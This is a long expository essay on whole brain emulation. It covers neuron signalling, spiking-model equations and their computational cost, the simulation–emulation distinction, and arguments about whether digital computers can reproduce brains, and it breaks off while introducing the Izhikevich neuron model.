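# Can computers emulate brains, and does strong AI need them to?

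## Neurons, emulation and the two meanings of strong AI

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain's workings into software closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would. The idea comes from computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical models of nerve cells and their networks. It also bears on an older dispute in artificial intelligence about whether a machine must resemble a brain to match human intelligence, or to have a mind at all. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute in Seattle, Muir (2026) reports that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that emulation of a human brain might come within the lifetime of people now alive.

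### How a neuron signals

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, dendrites and an axon, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the research funder Open Philanthropy. The dendrites are branching extensions that receive most incoming signals. The axon is a long projection that carries the cell's signal away. Its far end splits into branches. Each branch meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse.

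The signal starts as a voltage. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep ions such as sodium and potassium at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across a thin gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and open channels there, which shifts that cell's voltage.

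Excitatory synapses raise the potential of the receiving cell, and inhibitory synapses lower it. Modellers usually summarise the expected size of the effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the activity of the two cells and with other factors, and neuroscientists call these changes synaptic plasticity. Neurons also change how readily they respond to input in general, and over longer periods synapses grow and die.

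Neurons communicate through more than spikes and synapses. They also release peptides and gases that spread through the surrounding tissue, and neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells. Some neurons share direct electrical connections, called gap junctions. Glia, non-neuronal cells that biologists long thought only supported neurons, may also help process information. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith had the impression that current understanding of how the brain processes information is extremely limited, so it would be rash to claim we know that any of these mechanisms is unnecessary.

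The number of neurons in the human brain is fairly well established. Azevedo and colleagues (2009), whom Carlsmith cites, found an average of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain, and about as many non-neuronal cells. The number of synapses is much less certain, and the usual range is 10^14 to 10^15. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Max Schons describes a 2024 model from Fudan University that gave its 86 billion neurons an average of 600 synapses each, which he says is five to ten times too few. His estimate implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, or roughly 2.6 × 10^14 to 5.2 × 10^14 in total, which is within the usual range.

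The number of synapses also grows faster than the number of neurons as brains get larger. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website edition of a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). By these figures, a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's but five to ten million times as many synapses.

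### From the cell to an equation

Artificial neural networks, the basis of most current AI, borrow a few of these features. Each unit in such a network takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. An algorithm sets the weights during training by comparing the network's output with the desired output and adjusting each weight to reduce the error.

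A unit in an artificial neural network resembles a neuron in having many weighted inputs and a single output, but the differences are larger. The unit outputs a number instead of spikes. It has no voltage that persists from one input to the next, so its output doesn't depend on whether two signals arrive together or a moment apart. Some networks feed earlier outputs back in as later inputs, but in abstract steps rather than milliseconds. A typical network has one type of unit, while a brain has many types of cell. The network's weights also usually stay fixed after training, whereas synapses keep changing.

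The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, the simplest common spiking model, restores time and spikes. It describes the whole cell by one voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

When V reaches the threshold V_th, the model records a spike and puts V back to a reset value, V_reset.

The term dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. The leak, −(V − V_rest), pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, more strongly the further away it is. The term R I is the input, where I is the current flowing in from the synapses and R is the membrane's resistance, which converts that current into a voltage. The constant τ determines how quickly the voltage responds. Without input, the distance from rest shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting size in every interval of length τ. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the threshold and the reset are added as a separate rule. Whenever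 a connected neuron fires, the model adds a pulse of current to I in proportion to the synaptic weight, positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one.

Plausible values are −70 millivolts for the resting and reset voltage, −50 for the threshold and 20 milliseconds for τ. A steady input with R I = 15 millivolts raises the voltage towards −55, where it stays, so the neuron never fires. With R I = 30, the voltage rises towards −40 and crosses the threshold after τ ln(30/10), or about 22 milliseconds. It then resets and rises again, producing about 45 spikes a second. The timing of inputs also matters. Two brief pulses 2 milliseconds apart add up almost in full, but if they are 60 milliseconds apart, only 5 percent of the first pulse's effect remains when the second arrives.

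The LIF neuron is a point neuron, meaning it treats the cell as a single point with one voltage. It leaves out the shape of the dendrites and the individual ion channels. Richer models include these details but require more computation.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A computer solves the LIF equation in small time steps. At each step it calculates V − V_rest, multiplies R by I, subtracts the first result from the second, scales the difference by the length of the step divided by τ, and adds it to V. That makes five floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent.

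FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. With one-millisecond steps, simulating a single LIF neuron in real time takes 5,000 FLOP/s, excluding its synapses. Simulating an hour of its activity takes 18 million FLOP on any computer, and a computer running at 2,500 FLOP/s would finish in two hours.

The distinction matters most when comparing the computation needed to run an AI system with the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Even at its full speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s, a V100 graphics chip would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify the picture and more than a day to train the network. Hardware that can easily run a system may therefore be far too slow to train it.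 These figures don't include memory or the time a machine spends moving data, both of which Carlsmith treats as equally necessary for performance.

### Simulation and emulation

The standard distinction between a copy of a brain and a good imitation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

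They also put the idea formally. Let a system have a state x that develops by a rule f under an input u, and an output O that depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(u, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the other if its state also changes by the same rule f, under a one-to-one translation between the two systems' states. Because the states can be translated, a computer does not need membrane voltages to emulate a neuron, only numbers that correspond one to one with the voltages and change by the same rule.

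Sandberg and Bostrom's second wording is that an emulation contains all the relevant properties of a system and a simulation only some. They acknowledge that this distinction depends on which properties count as relevant. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and what the processor does with them, but not the electronics underneath. But to reproduce an analogue video effect, a programmer might well have to model the electronics in detail. Nobody yet knows how much of a brain's physical detail an emulation would have to reproduce.

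*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition, keeping the causal wording and tying it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". The same program can therefore be an emulation at one level but not at another. A network of LIF neurons that reproduced a brain's spikes through the same connections as the brain would emulate it at the level of spikes but not of ion channels.

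Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. They attribute this difference to an information bottleneck. A diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the state of the brain that wrote it, so very different brains could have produced the same pages. This is a good argument against the possibility of recovering a particular person from a text, but it is irrelevant to how capable a language model can become, since a system can solve problems well without being a copy of anybody.

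Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a whole-brain emulation as a "mechanistic simulation", which makes emulation a kind of simulation. Schons calls large language models successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Schons's two texts agree that language models reproduce human output by different means from the brain's, and differ only in whether they call this brain simulation.

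How much has to be in place before the stricter word applies? On their website Zanichelli and colleagues set five conditions for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which down to the individual synapse, constrains its wiring;
- it represents different types of cell;
- its neurons are at least point neurons;
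- it runs on the timescale of spikes.

This list omits plasticity, neuromodulators and a body, so a program that could never form a new memory might still qualify. Schons uses a much stricter working definition of what he calls biologically faithful emulation. It requires growth and pruning of connections, neurons divided into several compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. An emulation that meets the minimum may still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, so two models with the same level of detail can differ in fidelity.

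Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it represents, so a human model could omit 8.6 billion of them. The website edition raises the threshold to 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume. It presumably includes volume because a neuron count alone would let a modeller omit an entire region if it held few enough cells. Every model of a mammalian brain so far is a partial simulation, meaning that it covers less than the whole brain or leaves out much of the biology.

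### Two meanings of strong AI

The term "strong AI" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for a claim about minds. Weak AI treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with understanding and other mental states of its own, and that its program thereby explains human thought. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he rejected strong AI in this sense, arguing that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

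In the other sense, strong AI means AI that can do the cognitive work people can do. This is also commonly called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith frames this ability as task performance, meaning the right relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. A system can pass such a test however it arrives at its answer.

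Neither sense implies the other. A program could do every job a person can do and, if Searle is right, understand nothing. An accurate emulation of a mouse brain might have a mind of some sort and still be unable to write a line of code. A simulation, in the strict sense, could be enough for human-level performance, because performance is a matter of outputs. The case for copying the brain's causal dynamics is stronger if the goal is a machine with a mind, since having a mind may depend on what goes on inside the machine, though Searle denied that even a program of that kind would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, and "person emulation" for one that reproduces a particular mind. Applying either term to a program therefore assumes that Searle is wrong.

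Three questions remain once the terms are defined. Can an ordinary digital computer with enough time and memory emulate a brain in principle? How much fidelity does strong AI need, both for human-level performance and for having a mind? Is the scarce resource computing hardware, data about brains, or knowledge of the right algorithms? *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Carlsmith, writing about machines that match human performance by any route, warns that the right software may be very hard to create even if the hardware is fast enough. These claims concern different goals, so both could be correct.

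## Whether a digital computer can reproduce a neural network in principle

The claim that a computer could reproduce a brain can mean three things, which writers often confuse. It can mean that a brain's activity is computable, so that some program could calculate it to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory. It can mean that someone could afford the hardware and electricity for the calculation. Or it can mean that the computer could keep pace with the brain, producing a second of brain activity every second. A machine that took a million years to simulate one second of thought would show that the brain is computable but would have little other use. Buying more processors doesn't always make a simulation faster, because they can share the work within a time step but generally can't begin the next step until the current one is finished.

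Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task the brain can, and estimates how powerful it would have to be. Some philosophers and physicists have denied this assumption, so it needs its own defence.

### Neurons as logic

According to *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts were the first to use the mathematical notion of computation in a theory of the mind. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) makes five assumptions: (1) a neuron either fires completely or doesn't fire; (2) it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at about the same time; (3) the only delay that matters is at the synapse; (4) a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing; and (5) the wiring never changes.

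On these assumptions, the firing of a neuron is equivalent to a logical statement about what other neurons did one step earlier. Suppose neuron D needs two active inputs, receives one excitatory synapse each from A and B, and has an inhibitory synapse from C. Then:

D fires at time t if and only if A and B fired at t − 1 and C did not.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that, in a network without loops, a statement of this kind describes each neuron except the input neurons. They also proved the converse, that a network can be built to satisfy any such statement, as long as the statement is false when all the inputs are silent. The restriction is needed because these neurons never fire unprompted.

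McCulloch and Pitts use a sensory illusion as their worked example. A cold object held to the skin for a moment feels hot, but one held there for longer feels only cold. In their network, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. These rules, written as logical formulas, also specify how to wire the network.

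Learning violates the assumption that a network's wiring is fixed. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with this by replacing the learning network with an imaginary one that has fixed connections and behaves identically. They warned that this formal equivalence did not explain how learning happens. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the replacement simulates the learning network but does not emulate it.

Piccinini shows that the 1943 paper does not prove that networks of neurons can compute anything a digital computer can, although later writers often credited it with such a proof. McCulloch and Pitts recognised that their networks were weaker than Turing machines. A Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, follows a finite table of rules while reading and writing symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A network of N on-off neurons has no tape and can be in at most 2^N states,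 so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

This weakness makes the network easier to reproduce, because a computer can imitate any finite automaton. The program only has to store which neurons are firing now and apply the threshold rule to each. It doesn't have to list every possible state, which nobody could do for 86 billion on-off neurons, because the number of states has about 26 billion digits. But real neurons have continuously varying voltages and chemistry, so the argument has to cover more than on-off units.

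### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Turing argued that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could calculate by following an explicit procedure. This is the Church–Turing thesis, named also after the logician Alonzo Church. It concerns procedures, and it doesn't imply that a computer can reproduce a brain, since most of what a brain does isn't deliberate rule-following. That requires a different claim, which *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* carefully separates from the original:

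**Physical Church–Turing thesis:** the functions that physical systems can compute are exactly the functions that Turing machines can compute.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed the related principle that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch's universal machine was a quantum computer, and brain emulation does not require perfect simulation. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) also gives the version that matters for brains, in which a computer can approximate the behaviour of any physical process as closely as the purpose requires.

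All these statements are empirical. Mathematicians can describe machines that would exceed a Turing machine, such as the Zeno machine in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). It performs its first operation in half a second and each later operation in half the time of the one before, so it completes infinitely many operations within one second. The description contains no contradiction, but as far as anyone knows, the laws of physics rule the machine out. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) compares the thesis to the ban on perpetual motion, which began as repeated experience of failure and later became a law of thermodynamics. The comparison seems fair, because the thesis rests on a long record of physicists successfully simulating physical systems and has not been proved.

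Refuting this claim would require a well-tested physical theory whose equations no Turing machine could solve even approximately. Observing a system's behaviour would never be enough on its own, because any finite record of inputs and outputs is computable by a program that stores the record and reads it back. To count against brain emulation in particular, the uncomputable process would also have to occur in neurons and affect what they do. *Hypercomputation* describes a stranger possibility, a universe that contains uncomputable processes but offers no way to harness them. In that universe, nobody could build a machine able to simulate every physical situation.

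If the thesis is true, there is a program that reproduces the brain, but we can't tell from the thesis which variables the program has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues consider that a strictly empirical question, which researchers must settle by going back and forth between models and experiments.

### Turning a continuous voltage into arithmetic

The LIF neuron shows how a computer handles a quantity that changes continuously. Without input, the distance u between the voltage and its resting value obeys

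τ du/dt = −u,

and the exact solution is u(t) = u(0) e^(−t/τ). The 37 percent that remains after an interval of length τ, here 20 milliseconds, is more exactly e^(−1) = 0.3679.

The simplest numerical method, due to Leonhard Euler, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each short step Δt. The new value is

u_new = u − (Δt/τ) u = (1 − Δt/τ) u.

With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the computer multiplies u by 0.995 at each step. After 200 steps, the result is 0.995^200 = 0.3670, which is 0.25 percent too low.

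The error arises because the true decay slows slightly within each step, while Euler's method keeps the initial rate. Over 0.1 milliseconds the correct factor is e^(−0.005), or about 0.9950125. Each step is off by about 0.0000125, and 200 such errors add up to 0.0025. Using steps a tenth as long reduces the error in each step by a factor of a hundred but requires ten times as many steps, so the total error falls by a factor of ten.

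| Time step | Steps in 20 ms | Fraction remaining | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20 | 0.3585 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 0.3670 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000 | 0.3678 | 0.025% |
| exact solution | – | 0.3679 | – |

Correcting for the change in slope during each step also reduces the error, without making the steps shorter. The computer would then multiply by 0.9950125 instead of 0.995, which cuts the error after 200 steps to about 0.0004 percent. Rounding adds more error because the computer's usual number format keeps only about 16 digits, but programmers can use more if needed.

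Euler's method can also approximate the timing of spikes. With a steady input of R I = 30 millivolts and the values used earlier for the LIF neuron, the exact equation gives the first spike at 21.97 milliseconds, and Euler's method with steps of 0.1 milliseconds gives 22.0. More elaborate neuron models have more equations, but the procedure is the same. For any finite time and any tolerance above zero, a short enough step and enough digits will normally keep the calculated voltage within the tolerance. The exceptions occur when the voltage only just reaches the threshold, because a tiny error can then add or remove a spike.

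### Analog values and noise

A computer stores each number with a finite number of digits, whereas a synaptic weight might take any value on a continuous scale. Some mathematical results appear to show that the missing digits matter a great deal.

In a recurrent neural network, units feed their outputs back to one another. Such a network recognises a set of binary strings if it answers yes to every string in the set and no to every other string. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) summarises how the sets a network can recognise depend on its weights. Networks with whole-number weights are equivalent to finite automata, and those with fractional weights are equivalent to Turing machines. Networks with arbitrary real weights can recognise sets that no Turing machine can. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag,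 1992) describes a universal Turing machine built from only about 1,000 units with fractional weights.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved the result for real weights under precise conditions. The network has a fixed, finite number of units and binary inputs and outputs. At each step, unit i updates its value x_i by the rule

x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i ),

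where the u_j are input bits, and σ leaves a number between 0 and 1 unchanged, replaces anything lower with 0 and anything higher with 1. The weights may be any real numbers, and the units hold their values with unlimited precision. Given time that grows exponentially with the length of the string, such networks can recognise every possible set of binary strings, including sets that no Turing machine can recognise. If the time may grow only as a power of the length, they recognise exactly the sets in a class called P/poly. A Turing machine can match them there if someone supplies it with an extra string of "advice" for each length of input.

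In the proof, the extra power comes from information stored in a weight. For strings of any one length, a finite logic circuit gives all the right answers. Siegelmann and Sontag encode the circuits for length 1, length 2, length 3 and so on, one after another, as the base-9 digits of a single weight. The network measures the length of its input, reads along the digits until it reaches the right circuit, and runs it. One irrational weight is enough. Its digits could record whether each computer program in a list eventually stops, a question that Turing proved no machine can answer in general. The network would then be looking up answers stored in advance. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks (2023)* makes the correspondence exact, with the real weights serving as the advice.

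A brain would have to acquire such a weight and then read it. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a network running for T steps uses only a number of digits proportional to T. A digital computer given those digits could match the network's answers throughout the run. For the network to go beyond digital computers, its synapses would have to hold more digits the longer it ran. A thousand binary digits correspond to a precision of about one part in 10^301, which no synapse approaches. In their 1994 paper, Siegelmann and Sontag concede that their result may be irrelevant to cognition, because researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices. They also raise the possibility that the limited precision is in observers' measurements and that the system itself is exact.

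Noise is the stronger reply, because it disturbs the system whether or not anybody is measuring it. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered systems with a bounded range of states that update in steps. After each step, noise shifts the state at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly from one possible new state to the next, at least within each of a finite number of regions. The system must answer correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. They proved that such a system can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. This is true however small this noise is, whatever real values the weights have, and however long the system computes. Noise blurs neighbouring states together, so only finitely many differences between them can affect the answer.

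Maass and Orponen extend the theorem to spiking neurons by dividing time into windows of, for example, 30 milliseconds and treating the exact firing times within each window as part of the state. This brings the theorem reasonably close to biology.

The limit is tighter for common kinds of noise. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, and other noise that can move the network's state a long way, even if it very rarely does. They proved that if such a network must answer after a fixed number of steps per input symbol, it can recognise a set of strings only if the set consists of a finite list plus all strings with certain endings. For example, it can tell whether a long string ended in 0 but not whether it began with 0. This is because at every step there is some probability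 c that the noise erases all trace of the past, so any difference left by early inputs shrinks at least as fast as (1 − c)^r over r steps.

The theorem is compatible with people remembering the beginnings of things, because it is about strings of unlimited length and c can be very small. If c were one in a trillion for each millisecond, the proof would allow a network to retain an early input with 75 percent reliability for about 22 years.

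*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, however, also lists networks with random elements that are more powerful than Turing machines. Their unlimited information can be held in the exact value of a probability, such as the chance that a unit fires. But a network can only estimate a probability by counting events, and each further binary digit requires about four times as many events. The probability would also have to stay perfectly constant during the counting. Synapses change with use and temperature, so this is not a realistic way for a brain to outdo a computer.

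### Chaos and the noise floor

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If a brain is chaotic, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit will eventually change which neurons fire, and the simulation will diverge from the brain it copies.

Calculating with more digits delays the point at which chaos makes a simulation inaccurate. If errors grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds, an error in the sixteenth digit becomes as large as the value itself after about 1.6 seconds, and doubling the number of digits doubles that time. With enough digits, the calculation is possible for any finite period, so chaos doesn't make the equations uncomputable. In practice, though, nobody could measure the brain's starting state to even 16 digits.

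A brain could not repeat its own behaviour exactly, because ion channels open and close at random and synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. If the brain started again from the same state, as nearly as its own noise allows, and received the same inputs, its spikes would soon differ from those of the first run. The variation between such runs, called the noise floor, gives a reasonable standard for an emulation, which should differ from the brain no more than two runs of the brain would differ from each other.

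A neuron might respond to a flash of light with 10 spikes on average, and usually with between 7 and 13. A model that produces the same average and the same spread meets the standard, even if it gives 9 spikes on a trial where the real neuron gave 12. A model that averages 14 spikes fails, and so does one that produces exactly 10 every time, because it lacks the neuron's variability.

Turing made much the same argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. His example was an analog machine that calculates π slightly inaccurately. A digital computer can't predict the machine's exact answer, but it can choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities. An interrogator would then find it hard to tell the two apart.

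The noise floor also sets the tolerance in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of simulation. If a voltage starts 20 millivolts from rest, Euler's method with 0.1-millisecond steps is wrong by about 0.02 millivolts after 20 milliseconds. If random channel openings move the same voltage by 0.2 millivolts, a more accurate numerical method would help little. But even an error smaller than the noise can matter if it always goes in the same direction, because it can accumulate, while random errors tend to cancel out. A slight bias in a rule for synaptic learning could be invisible over a minute and ruin the model within a month. A fair test therefore has to compare averages and long-term changes as well as individual trials.

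*Computing over the Reals* draws a related distinction between sensitive and robust systems. A particular coin toss is virtually impossible to simulate numerically, because the result depends so strongly on how the coin leaves the hand. The paper suggests that the more interesting question is whether any robust system, meaning one whose behaviour survives small disturbances, is hard to simulate. A person's ability to recognise a friend or finish a sentence is robust, since it survives constant noise in the brain. Chaos does rule out using an emulation to forecast exactly what a particular person will do at a given time next week.

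### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can fully match a human mind. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

It starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Take any consistent formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and mechanical rules that never proves a contradiction, and suppose F is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, F can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose reason as follows:

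1. Suppose a computer program captures everything a mathematician can establish. The program then corresponds to a formal system F.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and so can see that its sentence G is true.
3. F can't prove G, so the mathematician can establish something that the program can't.
4. No program, therefore, captures everything the mathematician can establish.

Most of the dispute concerns step 2. The theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a standard formal system can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician needs to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960). If F described everything a human mathematician might come to believe, it would be enormously complicated, and there is no reason to think anyone could verify its consistency. Experts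 have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf identified a weaker conclusion that still holds, which is that perhaps each of us is a Turing machine but can't find out which one. That would limit our self-knowledge without ruling out that a computer could reproduce the brain.

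Penrose answers the charge of human error by saying that he is concerned with beliefs that mathematicians hold beyond doubt after correcting their mistakes. In *Shadows of the Mind* he also gives a second argument, in which a mathematician supposes that she is the system F, infers that F is sound because she trusts her own reasoning, and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), replied that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her reasoning is sound. Any reasoner with that certainty and modest logical ability would reach a contradiction, computer or not. This seems to be the decisive reply to the second argument.

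The argument is also weaker against brain emulation than against a theorem-proving program. An emulation calculates voltages and spikes, and the emulated mathematician's statements result from that calculation. They can include guesses, mistakes and changes of mind. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a consistent program for simulating neurons from producing the words "G is true", just as a weather program that does its arithmetic correctly can forecast rain on a dry day.

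### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose concluded from the Gödel argument that the brain must use some uncomputable physical process, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state, and that the choice of state is neither random nor computable. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), which places these collapses in microtubules, protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. In one version, each conscious event takes about 25 milliseconds to build up.

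The physicist Max Tegmark objected that superpositions wouldn't last long enough. Contact with surrounding particles destroys the relations between the parts of a superposition, a process called decoherence. He calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000) that this would take between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds in the brain, with microtubules taking the longest. Neurons operate over milliseconds, which is at least ten billion times longer.

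Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński argued in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model, with charges separated by much larger distances than Orch OR assumes. Their corrected figure was 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, contrary to what physicists expect. Even 10^−4 seconds is 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, they proposed that charged particles around the microtubules and ordered water in the surrounding gel shield them from disturbance, and the theory depends heavily on this shielding.

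Recent experiments give more reason to study microtubules but have not tested the crucial claim. Babcock and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, found that microtubules fluoresce more efficiently than their separate protein units, a sign of collective quantum behaviour in how they emit light. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Michael Wiest, who led that work, argued in a 2025 article in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* that the evidence supports a quantum theory of consciousness. But microtubules also carry materials around the cell, so the drug could have worked by classical means. Neither experiment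 measured a superposition lasting milliseconds in a living neuron, and neither bears on whether its collapse would be uncomputable.

Donadi and colleagues (2021), in *Underground Test of Gravity-Related Wave Function Collapse*, looked for the faint radiation predicted by a simple version of the idea that gravity causes wave function collapse. They didn't find it, and ruled that version out. Penrose's own proposal survives because it doesn't necessarily predict the radiation. But it still lacks an equation for how the collapse selects its result, so nobody can check whether the selection is uncomputable.

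Ordinary quantum mechanics poses no such threat, because a computer can solve its equations to any desired accuracy and draw the results of measurements from the predicted probabilities. But a general description of n two-state particles requires 2^n numbers, about 10^15 for 50 particles and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. *Semantics and simulation of communication in quantum programming* notes that the resources a Turing machine needs for the simulation grow at least exponentially in the most general case. Quantum mechanics therefore challenges a stronger claim, the extended Church–Turing thesis. *Computing over the Reals* defines this as the claim that if a physical system computes something in time T, a Turing machine can do it in time T^c for some constant c.

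The chemistry of neurons is quantum mechanical, like all chemistry, but modellers can usually summarise an ion channel by the measured rates at which it opens and closes. The computation required would grow exponentially only if the brain kept many particles in a joint superposition and used it to process information. Matthew Fisher suggested one such mechanism in *Quantum Cognition* (2015), based on the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms, which are better protected from their surroundings than most particles. If he is right, an emulation might need a quantum computer to run in a reasonable time, but the brain would still be computable.

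## How much detail a model neuron needs, and what it costs

Even if a brain's activity is computable, a programmer has to decide which parts of a neuron to simulate. Each added part adds computation and requires measurements to set its values. Existing models range from a single equation for a whole cell to simulations that track the motion of every atom in one ion channel.

Modellers usually measure the computation a model neuron needs by the number of FLOP required to simulate it for one millisecond. With Euler's method, each step takes the FLOP needed to evaluate the equations, plus one multiplication and one addition per variable (*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, 2026). The total is the FLOP per step times the number of steps in a millisecond. A model can therefore need a lot of computation because its equations are long or because it works only with very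 short steps.

### From one voltage to a branching cell

The LIF neuron, with its single voltage, needs the least computation of any spiking model. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counts four operations and a comparison with the threshold for each one-millisecond step. (The five operations counted earlier include a separate multiplication by the membrane's resistance.) Zanichelli and colleagues give a practical range of 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond.

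Izhikevich lists 20 features of how real neurons respond to injected current. Some cells fire in bursts, others start fast and slow down, and some cells in the thalamus fire when inhibition ends. The LIF neuron reproduces only a few of these features. It fires regularly under a steady input, and faster under a stronger one. Inhibition only pushes its voltage away from the threshold, so the LIF neuron can't fire when inhibition ends, as those thalamic cells do. Izhikevich calls it "one of the worst models to use in simulations", unless the purpose is mathematical analysis.

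His own model, from 2003, adds a recovery variable u that opposes firing. With the voltage v in millivolts and time in milliseconds, it reads:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

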